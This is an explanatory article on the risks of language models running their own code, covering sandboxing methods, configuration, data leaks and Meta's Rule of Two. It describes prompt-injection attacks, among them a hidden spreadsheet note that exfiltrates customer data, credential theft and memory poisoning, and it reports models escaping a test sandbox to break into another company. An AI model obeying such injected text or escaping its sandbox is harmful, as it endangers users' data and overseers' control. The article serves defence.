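# When language models run the code they write: risks, sandboxing and the security of the execution environment

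## How a language model comes to run the code it writes

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It can write a computer program, but the program does nothing until a machine runs it. In many current products, the software around the model runs the program. This software, which developers call scaffolding or a harness, also passes inputs to the model, runs any tools it calls for, and returns the results. ChatGPT, for instance, can take a file of numbers, write a short program to analyse it, have the program run, and show the user a graph, all within one reply.

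Such products come in two main forms. A code interpreter is a feature that runs model-written code, usually on the provider's servers, and returns text, charts or files. A coding agent is a system in which a model repeatedly writes code or commands, has them run and reads the results, often on the user's own machine. In both, the code runs in an execution environment, which is the machine plus the files, network access, credentials and limits that the code has there. A credential is a password, key or token that lets code act on another system. A sandbox is an execution environment built to limit what code inside it can read, change or contact.

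### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's computer. The scaffolding sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and other text, including standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note on the current folder and permissions. The model responds with either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The scaffolding, not the model, runs the command, then adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until a response contains no tool calls, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of them.

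As Bolin points out, the main product of a coding agent is usually the code it has written or edited on the machine. These changes are side effects, meaning lasting changes that running code makes beyond the answer it returns. A user who reads only the agent's final message knows only about the side effects it mentions.

The loop also returns error messages to the model. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation, a model whose code fails to run can keep rewriting and running it until it succeeds. But code can run to the end and still give a wrong answer, for example by adding up the wrong column. The model then gets no error message to act on, so the loop helps much more with crashes than with wrong answers, unless someone has written a test that catches them.

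With a text-only model, the user receives a snippet of code, copies it and runs it, and can stop at any point. An interpreter removes these steps, which is its selling point. Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter* describes the result as a finished answer instead of a snippet to run yourself. Nobody has to read the code before it runs, and a bad line takes effect immediately. The model then uses the output in its next step, so an early misreading can affect everything after it. Text that a stranger wrote in a file or on a web page can also enter the prompt as ordinary program output.

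People did not always read code carefully before pasting it, but the loop makes reading optional by design, and some developers now skip it. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 1,000 papers on vibe coding, in which developers judge AI-written code by watching what it does instead of reading it line by line. The survey gives no figure for how many people work this way. Many coding agents involve the user again through an approval prompt, a request that the user allow an action before the scaffolding carries it out.

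### History

Researchers were running model-written code in sandboxes before they began feeding the results back to the model. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's first Codex model in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested it on 164 hand-written programming problems by running its answers against automatic tests. At 200 samples per problem, one pass through the set produced 32,800 programs, far too many to read before running them. They therefore built a sandbox to stop the programs from altering a host or network, persisting on it, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out. The results were used only to score the code and were not returned to the model. OpenAI brought execution to ordinary users in 2023 with ChatGPT's Code Interpreter. In *Expanding ChatGPT Code Interpreter with Python packages, Deno and Lua*, the software developer Simon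 Willison described an early version that ran Python without network access, accepted CSV and Excel files and drew charts from them. A year later, *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed CodeAct, in which the model acts by writing Python code instead of fixed-format tool calls and receives the results and errors as its next input. On 82 tasks that needed several tools, the best of the 17 models tested, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% with code and 53.7% with the next best format, and it needed about two fewer rounds with code. Part of the gain came from using one piece of code to apply a series of tools to every item in a list. This makes oversight harder, because a person who approves one such action approves everything inside it.

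The coding agents of 2025 and 2026 brought the loop to the user's machine and widened the range of code it could run. OpenAI launched Codex CLI in April 2025. In September, Anthropic gave its Claude models a code interpreter built around Bash, the command language of Unix-like systems. By January 2026 ChatGPT's interpreter could run Bash too, as Willison found by trying it (Willison, 2026, *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*). He remarked that an agent with Bash can do almost anything a person can do by typing commands. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026. In a statement he reproduced, the company said that Work runs in the cloud on the web and on phones, while the desktop app can also use local files and programs with the user's permission.

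### The provider's machine and the user's own

The hosted setting is the more uniform of the two. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* documentation describes a container, an isolated compartment on a server, with one processor, 5 GiB of memory, no internet access and no files outside its own workspace. Oracle's *Code Interpreter* also runs without external network access, and OpenAI discards the data in a Code Interpreter container after 20 minutes without use. Code in these containers can reach copies of the files the user uploaded and anything earlier code left there, so damaging an uploaded file leaves the user's original intact.

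Providers expect arbitrary code to run in these containers. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, noted that OpenAI pays outsiders who report flaws, but not for running code inside the interpreter's sandbox, which is an intended feature. A reporter has to show that code ran outside the sandbox.

Code with "no internet access" may still receive files that the scaffolding fetches for it. In January 2026 ChatGPT's container could not open outbound connections, but Willison found that it could install software packages through a proxy that OpenAI ran, and that a separate tool could download files into it. Cloud versions of coding agents are less restricted. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* guide, Codex in the cloud works offline by default after setup, but users can switch on internet access. Anthropic routes cloud sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, through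 a proxy that permits only the destinations on an allowlist.

The files on the user's own machine are originals, and there are usually many of them, along with credentials. Anthropic gives the example of SSH keys, which let their holder log in to other computers, and which a compromised agent could send to an outsider if its network access weren't limited. A provider that controls the machine can reduce this risk. In the cloud version of Codex, for example, OpenAI removes configured secrets before the model starts work. A laptop has no such step, so keys tend to stay where their owner keeps them.

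Local agents can run commands in a sandbox, but much else that happens in a session may fall outside it. By default, Codex lets commands write only to the active workspace, blocks their network access and asks the user before going further. Claude Code also has a sandbox for commands, but individual developers have to opt into it. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the tool that runs shell commands, not to MCP servers, which are add-on programs that connect a model to outside services. In Claude Code, the built-in file tools work directly on the host, subject to permission rules, and Anthropic says that local MCP servers and hooks (commands that users set to run automatically at certain points) have the user's full access.

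### Where harm comes from

Harm can start with the user, with somebody else's text, or with the model.

A malicious user asks for code that attacks the machine it will run on. This is chiefly a problem for hosted services, where the machine belongs to the provider and other customers' work may sit close by. On a personal laptop it hardly arises, since a person who wants to delete their own files needs no language model to do it. (A laptop that belongs to an employer is another matter.)

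In prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in content the model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The content could be a web page, an email, a comment in a program or a cell in a spreadsheet. The loop makes this possible because it puts the user's request and the output of every tool in the same prompt. Scaffolding can label each item by origin, but the model may ignore the labels. OpenAI warns Codex users that prompt injection can cause the agent to fetch and follow untrusted instructions. *SandboxEval* (2025), a paper on testing environments for untrusted code, makes the related point that outsiders could manipulate models into compromising the systems they operate on.

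The third source is the model's own mistake or overreach, with no adversary involved. *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis* (Al Awad, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) notes that code generated by the system it describes could accidentally overwrite files, exhaust memory or leak private data. A model can also confuse one environment with another. Anthropic reports that when Claude has both a hosted container and a tool on the user's side, it can pick the wrong one or act as if the two shared files. In cases of overreach, the code works as written but does more than the user asked. For example, a request to tidy a folder doesn't clearly give permission to empty it.

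In 2021, Chen and colleagues had already cited malice and error as reasons for their sandbox, since public programs have unknown intent and generated ones are often incorrect. Prompt injection was not possible in their test because the model read only problems that the researchers had written.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one cause may not work for another. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may stop a malicious user, but it doesn't prevent mistakes in a harmless task. An approval prompt gives an honest user a chance to catch an injected or mistaken command, but a malicious user will approve a harmful one. A sandbox limits the damage from all three causes, but everything the user has placed inside it remains exposed. It can also be hard to tell afterwards which of the three occurred. Even when a log shows the command that deleted a file, someone must review all the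 text the model had read by then to rule out an injection.

### One request, step by step

Suppose that the owner of a small shop uploads a sales spreadsheet to a hosted interpreter and asks for a chart of monthly revenue.

An owner who uploads a spreadsheet trusts the provider to keep the data private and separate from other users' files. The spreadsheet may also contain the names and addresses of the owner's customers, who have not agreed to the upload.

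Next, the scaffolding gives the model information about the file's contents. In the system that Al Awad and colleagues built, the prompt includes column names, data types, a few sample rows and representative values. Someone other than the file's owner probably wrote some of this data, for example a customer who filled in a box for delivery notes. The provider now relies on the model to treat every cell as data, and so does the owner, most likely without knowing it. If the model instead obeys an instruction contained in a note, this is called prompt injection.

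The model then writes the code. The shop owner trusts it to have understood the request, for example that "revenue" means the column after refunds and that the dates put the day before the month. The owner may be able to inspect the code, as in Al Awad and colleagues' system, but someone who needs the interpreter might not know how to check it.

When the scaffolding runs the code, the provider trusts the sandbox, so it doesn't need to trust the code. Al Awad and colleagues' sandbox permits only approved libraries, blocks access to files and the network, and limits time and resources. They accept that some legitimate tasks fail as a result. The owner relies on the same limits to keep the customer list from leaking.

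Perhaps the first attempt fails because forty rows have dates in an unexpected format. The error goes back to the model, which revises the program to skip any row it cannot read. The second attempt runs. The owner does not know that the first one failed, but is trusting the model to have repaired the program sensibly.

Finally, the chart appears with a sentence or two of explanation. The owner trusts that the chart matches the data and that the explanation matches what the code did. ChatGPT's activity panel provides a partial check by showing the commands and their output. Willison values it because the model can claim in its reply to have run something but cannot fake those logs. The check only helps if the owner opens the panel and knows that forty missing rows would matter.

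When Willison asked ChatGPT for twenty years of Los Angeles air quality data without uploading a file, it found an Excel file on the web, downloaded it into the container and began plotting it. He was therefore trusting a file he had never seen, from a publisher the model had picked. He then wondered whether an injected instruction could make the download tool leak private data by hiding the data in a file's address. His attempts failed because the tool refused addresses that had not already appeared in the conversation. He found this encouraging, and was curious whether it would hold against an experienced attacker.

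If the shop owner gives the same request to a coding agent on the office computer, the program opens the original spreadsheet rather than a copy uploaded to a container, although the text that the model reads still goes to its provider. Skipping forty rows for a chart does little harm, but a program that "cleans" the file and saves it under the same name changes the shop's records. The folder may also hold the payroll, and the browser may be logged in to the bank. Whether the code can access either depends on settings the owner may never have looked at.

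## How the execution environment is isolated, and what each method guarantees

An ordinary program cannot access the disk, the network or other programs directly. It must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, by making requests called system calls. Isolation methods differ mainly in where these requests are checked and which kernel carries them out. Code that exploits a flaw in a kernel can bypass every rule that kernel enforces, so it can also threaten anything else that relies on the same kernel.

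### From language filters to separate kernels

The weakest method restricts what the program's code can contain. The scaffolding either searches the code for forbidden functions or libraries before running it and rejects it if it finds any, or runs it in a cut-down version of the language. The approved-library rule in Al Awad and colleagues' system is an example. Such a filter takes almost no time or memory, but it rejects harmless programs that need a forbidden library. On its own it guarantees little, because code that passes has the same memory, files and permissions as the program that runs it. A language like Python also offers many ways to perform the same operation, and the filter has to cover all of them. Even an approved data library opens and overwrites files in normal use.

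Scaffolding that inspects each command before it starts has a related gap. Once an approved command launches another program, the scaffolding can neither see nor control what that program does. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, describes this in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The team says attackers often use the gap to reach a forbidden tool through a permitted one.

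Operating-system rules close this gap. The kernel applies them to a running program, called a process, and to every process it starts. On Linux, seccomp limits the system calls a process may make. It can stop a process from opening network connections, but it can't block access to one file while allowing access to another, because its filter can check only the numbers in a request, not the file name. Landlock, a newer Linux feature, limits a process to particular folders and, on recent kernels, to particular network ports. On macOS, Seatbelt covers files and the network in one set of rules.

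A process under these rules still shares the host's kernel and runs under the user's account, with access to whatever the rules allow. It starts about as fast as any other program and needs hardly any extra memory. The main drawback is compatibility, because a program fails if it needs a forbidden call, sometimes with an error that suggests a different cause. Older Linux kernels also lack Landlock. For a coding agent on a laptop, this is often the practical choice because the agent can work on the user's real project with the tools already installed.

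A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a private view of the machine. On Linux, containers rely mainly on two kernel features. Namespaces limit what the container's processes can see, giving them their own process list, network interfaces and file tree. Cgroups (control groups) cap the processor time, memory and other resources those processes can use. But containers still share the host's kernel. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Security standard containerisation* defines them as isolated user spaces on the same shared host. *Containers are not automatically secure*, from the technology consultancy Xebia, concludes that a kernel bug or a badly chosen mount can defeat the separation.

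In exchange, containers start almost as quickly as ordinary processes, need no memory for a second kernel, and run most Linux software unchanged. Virtual machines lost ground to containers because of slow start-up and performance overhead, according to Edera's *What We Wish We Knew About Container Isolation*.

Containers also differ widely in how strongly they isolate code. *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (raesene, 2022) notes that Microsoft does not treat process-based Windows containers as a security barrier. On Linux, the developers of two container systems, Docker and LXC, disagree about which protection should come first, according to iVision's *Most important container security setting*. Docker's developers prefer to run the application as an ordinary user instead of the administrator. LXC's developers give priority to user namespaces, which make an administrator inside the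 container an ordinary user outside it.

The word "namespaces" can also cause confusion because Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run containers across a group of servers, uses it for a feature that has little to do with the kernel's namespaces. The Government of Canada's *Additional Micro-services and Container Security Guidelines* explains that Kubernetes namespaces control which users can reach which workloads, but do not by themselves separate the workloads on a physical machine.

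gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the code and the host's. It runs as an ordinary program, which is why engineers call it a user-space kernel. It receives the container's system calls, carries out most of them itself and passes a much smaller set of requests to the host. An attacker would therefore need to break gVisor before having a real chance at the host's kernel. Chen and colleagues used it for their 2021 sandbox. Its developers warn that programs which make many system calls run more slowly and that gVisor doesn't implement every call that Linux offers. A long calculation barely notices the difference, while a program that opens thousands of small files may slow down badly. The containers also still compete for one machine's resources, so they need cgroup limits as before, a point made in Aqua Security's *Container isolation techniques*.

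A virtual machine gives the code its own kernel. A hypervisor, software that relies on special processor features, presents this guest kernel with what looks like a separate computer. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services built, reduces the virtual machine to the few devices that a short job needs, and engineers call the result a microVM. Amazon's specification for a small machine allows up to 125 milliseconds for the guest to start its first program and up to 5 MiB of memory overhead beyond what the guest itself uses. Code that takes over the guest kernel still has to get through the hypervisor. Aqua Security considers the hypervisor a harder target than a full Linux kernel because it exposes far less software to attack. Virtual machines on the same host still share its hardware and the host kernel behind the hypervisor. Firecracker also needs a host that supports hardware virtualisation,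 which some rented cloud machines do not.

WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that web browsers and some other programs can run, does not fit on this ladder. WebAssembly code can address only its own block of memory and cannot make system calls. It can act on the outside world only through functions that the host program supplies, so code without a file function cannot open a file. How much this guarantees depends on the quality of the host program and on which functions its developer supplies. WebAssembly programs start quickly and use little memory, but somebody has to compile all the software to the format first, including the C and Fortran inside Python's scientific libraries. The code also cannot start other programs in the usual way. These limits are acceptable for an interpreter that charts a spreadsheet inside the user's browser, but mostly not for a coding agent that has to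 run a project's build tools.

### Settings that the method leaves open

Whichever isolation method a provider picks, someone still has to decide what goes into the environment. If a user mounts a home folder in a microVM, making it accessible from inside, the microVM protects the host's kernel but not the folder. A read-only mount prevents the code from damaging the files but still lets it read them all. A writable copy protects the original from damage, but the code can still read and change the copy. It is therefore safest to leave the folder out of the environment.

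Network access lets code send data out and bring further programs in. Operators work hardest to control egress, meaning any path by which data can leave the environment. They can block the network entirely or, less strictly, route all traffic through a proxy, a server that permits only the destinations on an allowlist. Name lookups need limits too, because a request to translate a site's name into an address can carry data out. NVIDIA recommends sending these requests only to designated, trusted servers.

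Code can use any credential it can read. An operator can keep credentials out of the sandbox entirely, or have a proxy outside it add them to approved requests so that the code never holds them. With the proxy, an attacker cannot steal the key, but the code can still make any approved request the key allows, including a harmful one. Using a read-only key that expires within the hour reduces the remaining risk.

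Limits on processor time, memory, disk space and running time protect other sessions and the operator's bill from runaway programs, such as endless loops. They do almost nothing to keep data confidential, because a program can copy a customer list using very little of these resources.

Isolation also depends on how long the environment lasts. If each session gets a new one, the next user finds no leftover data to read, and any planted file is deleted with the old environment. The user also loses installed packages and intermediate results. *SandboxEval* cites researchers who found a deployed product in which one session could read files uploaded in another.

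The shop owner's spreadsheet from the previous section shows how these settings combine. The hosted session needs one file, Python with its charting libraries, and a way to return a picture. The numbers in this configuration are illustrative. Xebia's example for a small application sets tighter limits of 256 MB of memory, 64 MB of temporary space and 100 processes, but a large spreadsheet could exhaust that memory.

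| Setting | Choice for this session | Harm that it removes or reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | gVisor or a microVM | A flaw in the host's kernel gives the code a direct way to other customers' work |
| Input | A read-only copy of the one spreadsheet | The code overwrites the original or reads the payroll |
| Output | One writable folder, whose programs cannot run | The code alters the installed software or leaves a program there to run later |
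| Account | An ordinary user who cannot gain further privileges | The code changes system files or loosens the other settings |
| Network | None, with the libraries installed in advance | The code sends the customer list to an outsider, downloads further programs or attacks other machines |
| Credentials | None | The code acts on the owner's email, bank or cloud accounts |
| Processor, memory and processes | One processor, 2 GB, 100 processes | A runaway program starves other sessions |
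| Disk | 500 MB | Endless output fills the server's disk |
| Time | 60 seconds for each run | A program that never finishes keeps the processor busy |
| Lifetime | Deletion at the end of the session | Another customer reads what remains, or a planted file affects later work |

Several of the settings overlap on purpose. If an engineer turns on the network so that the owner can convert sales into euros, the absence of credentials still keeps the code out of the owner's accounts. But the code can now send out the customer list, so it would be better to keep the network off and have the scaffolding fetch the exchange rates and place a copy in the session. Even with the network off, data can leak through channels the sandbox permits, such as the output the code has to return to the owner and the model. None of the settings would make the program count the forty rows it skipped.

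### What NVIDIA and the NCSC advise

A coding agent needs more freedom than a charting session. It has to edit a real project, install packages and run the project's own tools. NVIDIA's red team wrote its advice for this case, with prompt injection from sources such as repositories (shared collections of project files) as the main threat. It treats three controls as mandatory:

- Block network access except to known-good destinations, to prevent theft of data and remote control of the machine.
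- Block writes outside the active workspace, and enforce this in the operating system. Some files in a user's home folder run automatically, so an agent that can change them can have its code run later, outside the sandbox.
- Block changes to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are. Hooks and the start-up commands of MCP servers often run outside the sandbox, and a malicious hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies it.

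The red team does not allow the agent to change a configuration file, even with the user's approval. A user who wants a change has to edit the file by hand.

The red team recommends six further controls. The agent should not be able to read files outside the workspace, and the sandbox should contain the whole development program, including its hooks and MCP servers, rather than just the command tool. The sandbox should preferably be a virtual machine, so that it has its own kernel. Any action that would break the isolation rules should require the user's approval every time, even if the user has approved the same action before. Secrets should be added to the agent's requests from outside the sandbox, as described above, and operators should clear out old sandboxes before code and secrets accumulate in them.

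The red team also worries that people stop reading approval prompts when they see too many, so it proposes tiers of access that keep prompts occasional. A company blocks access to its most sensitive files with rules that no employee can override. The agent can freely read and write files in the workspace, except for configuration files. An allowlist covers a few named exceptions, and everything else needs the user's approval each time.

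This ranking is expert judgement based on the red team's experience of attacks, rather than a measured comparison of the controls. It also leaves out inaccurate output, which NVIDIA considers the user's responsibility. The order of importance may not apply to a hosted spreadsheet session, because four of the nine controls concern files or configuration that such a session would hardly contain.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published separate advice on containers and agents. Its February 2024 guidance on containers covers using trusted software in container images, running containers securely, protecting exposed data and what to expect from cloud providers, according to LexisNexis (2024). It published its advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for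 Agentic AI Systems* describes this advice as interim, with formal guidance to replace it.

Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC grades isolation on two scales, one for compute and one for the network. The compute scale runs from an agent with no isolation from other workloads to an agent on dedicated hardware, which isolates it more than a microVM does because it no longer shares a processor with other workloads. The network scale has four levels, from unrestricted access to no external access. With no external access, the model has to run locally, since an agent needs a connection to query a remote model. For particularly risky work, the NCSC favours a disconnected environment with the tools and information downloaded in advance.

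An agent could discover a flaw in its own sandbox, so the NCSC also asks for several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC also wants the agent's code, the supporting infrastructure and the servers that run the model kept apart where possible. Operators must be able to halt an agent at once, which may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model as well as stopping the process. In *Securing AI testing environments*, Australia's national cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) asks operators to test their shutdown procedures in advance. That publication covers only test environments, where staff may have deliberately switched off a model's safeguards.

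Press accounts differ on how widely the NCSC's advice on sandboxes applies. Infosecurity Magazine links sandboxes to higher-risk deployments, while Turner and Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* report that agents should always run in one. The stricter reading fits the NCSC's warning that a model's internal safeguards are not enough where failure would have serious consequences. All of these accounts or Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, report that warning in some form.

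### Testing whether a sandbox does what its settings promise

An operator can follow every recommendation above and still make a mistake in one line of a settings file. *SandboxEval* offers a way to check for such mistakes, using 51 small handwritten Python programs that try, inside the environment, what hostile code might try. Nineteen look for information about the system, its directories and its files. Seventeen concern changes to files and permissions. Eight try to communicate with the outside, for example by web request, email or cloud storage, and the remaining seven cover dangerous operations such as exhausting the disk or shutting the machine down. The researchers also had Code Llama models generate similar tests, but much of that code was unusable and its outcomes were hard to assess, so they kept to the handwritten set.

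The suite was tried on a running copy of Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff ran untrusted code in a container under gVisor, as an ordinary user, with limits on resources and time. It blocked all network traffic except to a few internal addresses that Kubernetes needs, and it supplied data as read-only copies.

The researchers did not carry out every action, because some could have damaged a badly configured system. They ran the information tests directly. For changes to files, they checked whether the code had permission, and for many of the dangerous operations they used a harmless substitute. For instance, they took a blocked connection as evidence that a flood of web requests would fail.

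Dyff blocked all eight kinds of outside communication and all seven dangerous operations. The code could write to nearly 6,000 files, but only in two directories, one for temporary files and one for information about running processes. The researchers found no easy route from either to the host. The code could also read details of the processor, memory and disk, but the researchers thought these would do little to help it escape.

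The environment variables, which are settings that a system passes to the programs it starts, were more of a concern. Here they included keys, internet addresses and other sensitive values. Dyff itself had put these values inside the container, so the exposure had nothing to do with gVisor or the network rules. After finding this, the researchers reviewed whether the code needed them. Because the network was blocked, code could not simply have sent the values to an outsider, but a later change to the network rules would have made the mistake much more serious.

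On a research laptop, the same attempts at outside communication all succeeded, as did forced restarts and shutdowns. The comparison shows how much a configured environment can block, but not how much of the difference came from gVisor, because Dyff also had different account settings, network rules and resource limits. The suite covers only one platform and one programming language. Where it substitutes a safer test for a dangerous action, the result can indicate a risk but doesn't prove that the action itself would fail. None of the 51 tests searches for unknown kernel flaws, so an environment that passes could still have one.

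### Type of isolation or configuration?

Engineers disagree about which deserves more attention, and several of them have a commercial interest in the answer. Edera, which sells stronger isolation for containers, argues that one compromised container can endanger everything else on the host and that newer forms of virtualisation perform about as well as containers. Northflank runs its customers' workloads in microVMs and also describes separate kernels as stronger isolation. Their point about the shared kernel is sound, but neither company has much commercial reason to tell a customer that a well-configured container would be enough.

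According to an essay on longform.social, an attack on the kernel can break out of a container in cases where a virtual machine would contain it. The essay lists three vulnerabilities, with catalogue numbers from 2019 to 2024, that affected correctly configured production containers. It argues that hardening a container is still worthwhile, because a hardened configuration can separate people who distrust each other, while Docker's default settings do not. The essay's own examples limit this claim, since careful settings may not help against a flaw that nobody has patched.

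In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder argues that configuration matters most. Coder sells environments for developers and coding agents, so he has a commercial interest in the question. His main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models left a test sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He believes a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. He may be right, but he acknowledges that OpenAI did not publicly specify how it isolated the compute, or what resource limits and file boundaries it set. He also says the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in the proxy that served as the permitted exit. No proxy setting would have removed that flaw, though the operator could have done without the exit or put a second barrier behind it.

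He recommends the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a scoring scheme from March 2026, to make such disputes more precise. It scores seven layers separately: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and monitoring. A layer gets 0 if nothing enforces it and 1 if the code could ignore the rule. It gets 2 if software enforces a rule that an operator could reconfigure, 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly, and 4 if the protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox. An environment counts as protected against data theft only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2, and the compute isolation score does not affect this. The taxonomy includes scores for 26 products, but nearly all of them come from documentation rather than testing, so a buyer should treat them as claims to check.

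Other evidence supports paying more attention to settings. *SandboxEval* cites an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges. NVIDIA, which has its own sandbox product to promote, lists three mandatory controls, all concerning the network or files, and only recommends a separate kernel. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has found that frontier models can escape containers that are weakly configured or unpatched. In AISI's own incident, described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the agents acted through internet access that the evaluators had given them, so they did not need to escape.

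The best isolation method depends largely on what else is on the machine. A provider that runs code from many customers on one machine has good reason to give each customer a separate kernel, since a single flaw in a shared one could expose them all. raesene reports similar advice from the payment card industry, written years before the current coding agents, to consider hypervisors or dedicated sandboxes for high-risk workloads. On a personal laptop, mostly the user's own files and keys need protecting. A microVM with the home folder mounted and the network open protects them less well than an ordinary process that has access to neither.

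*Sandboxing and AI*, by the security engineer akingscote (2026), similarly argues that a ready-made sandbox may be enough for a coding agent on a laptop, but that tests of a model's hacking ability need several nested layers, with gVisor inside Kubernetes and monitoring that can change the rules while the agent runs. Each layer has its own settings, so a stronger design also gives the operator more to misconfigure.

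## Why an intact sandbox can still leak data or do damage

A sandbox has to allow some access for the code to be useful, such as a file to read, a folder to write in or a service to contact. Any of these can be a route for harm, even when the isolation works perfectly. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent much like a code interpreter, which answers business questions by querying a company's databases and analysing the results in Python. The paper recommends running the Python in a sandbox, but warns that information from the database can still leak through the analysis and the charts.

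### What a thief needs

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it can access private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send data out. The attacker can use that text to instruct the model what to fetch and where to send it. Willison expects such attacks to work often because models cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's.

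Removing any one of the three prevents the leak. If the agent has no access to private data, an attacker can still take control of it but has no private data to steal. If it reads only text from people the user trusts, the attacker has no way to instruct it. If it can't send anything out, the data stays inside even when the model follows the injected instructions. According to Willison, the companies behind ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and other products usually fixed reported leaks by blocking the route through which data could get out.

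It is hard to identify every way data can leave, though. Willison includes any tool that can make a web request, whether to call another service, load an image or offer a link for the user to click. A single add-on can supply all three conditions. The MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could read public reports that anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish proposed changes that exposed the private material. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* also describes a 2025 demonstration by the security company PromptArmor, in which tiny text on a web page led Google's coding tool Antigravity to collect credentials and send them out through its own browser.

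### Damage without theft

Destroying data requires much less than leaking it. The code needs only permission to change something valuable and one wrong instruction. This can happen without an attacker and without any data leaving the sandbox. *Sandboxing*, the documentation for the workflow software Flyte, lists among the risks of model-written code a single database command that deletes every row in a table of orders. The database will carry out the command if the program has a valid login with the right to delete. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly warn that an assistant that tidies files through a command line might accidentally delete many of them.

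NVIDIA's rule against writes outside the workspace does not protect the project inside it. Making changes reversible or limiting what the code can change helps, for example with a backup that the code cannot reach, or a database account that can add rows but not delete them.

### An instruction hidden in a cell

Suppose a customer used the delivery note on the shop's order form to tell the model to collect the customer list and send it to an outside address. The owner has never noticed this note among the thousands in the spreadsheet, but it falls in one of the sample rows that the scaffolding puts in the prompt, and the model follows the instruction.

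If the sandbox has no network access, the code can gather the names and addresses but can't send them out. The data can still leave through the model's reply. If the model puts it into the web address of an image, and the chat page loads images automatically, the owner's browser sends it out. That request doesn't pass through the sandbox, so the provider has to block it in the chat page. Even if no data can leave, the attacker can spoil the result, for example by making the code leave out a bad month or delete the session's copy of the file.

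Now suppose the provider lets the code contact one outside service, an online storage site where the owner keeps finished charts. An ordinary allowlist controls which destination the code can contact, but not whose account it uses or what it does there. The attacker can open an account on the same site, and the proxy will allow uploads to it because the site is permitted. If the site lets users publish a file or email a link to it, the code can do that too. Allowing a service therefore lets the code do whatever the service will do on request. A service that only returns exchange rates offers an attacker little. For the storage site, a stricter proxy could attach the shop's own credential, reject any other, and permit uploads to only one folder. The list would then stay in the shop's account, although the code could still overwrite older charts.

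Connecting the owner's email account is riskier still. If the email tool runs outside the sandbox, turning off the sandbox's network doesn't affect it. The account gives the agent private data, a way to send it out, and a steady flow of text from strangers. An agent that follows the hidden note could email the customer list to the attacker, delete messages or write to a supplier in the owner's name. The owner could restrict the tool to known recipients, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent could still ask a coworker to approve something or ignore an alert. Even an owner who reads every draft may miss data hidden in invisible characters.

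### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns similar conditions into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

A new session begins with an empty prompt. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should act only if a person or another reliable check validates what it does. Because the last property includes changing things, the rule, unlike Willison's conditions for theft, also covers an injected instruction to delete data.

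Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The developer can let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real data, or let it read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The shop owner's session without a network or connected accounts is also acceptable, because it has untrusted cells and private data but cannot act on the outside world. Connecting the email account without supervision would break the rule, because the session could then do all three.

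Meta proposes filtering everything a coding agent reads by who wrote it if the agent runs its code on a company's internal systems. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it might research a problem on the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any malicious text it found is still in its prompt, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

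That internal coding agent follows the rule but can still wreck a production system by mistake. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may blindly confirm a warning. It also says the rule fits some useful agents badly, such as background processes where stopping for a person is disruptive. Meta responds that the rule supplements older principles, such as granting as few permissions as possible.

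A fresh session gives less protection when the agent keeps a memory between sessions. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a document about Albert Einstein led the assistant to store a malicious instruction. In a later conversation, an agent can treat such stored text as trusted guidance. Developers who rely on the Rule of Two therefore also need to control what an agent may write to its memory. Sorting input by source has limits too, because a malicious email may come from a colleague.

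### Code that can call only fixed functions

Developers can also limit what the generated code can do. In a design that *Sandboxing* calls code mode, the model writes a program in a restricted form of Python that has no direct access to files or the network. The program can only call tools that developers registered in advance, which run separately in containers. The shop's version might have one function that reads a month's sales and another that draws a chart. Even if the model followed the hidden note's instruction to send an email, its code would have no function for doing so.

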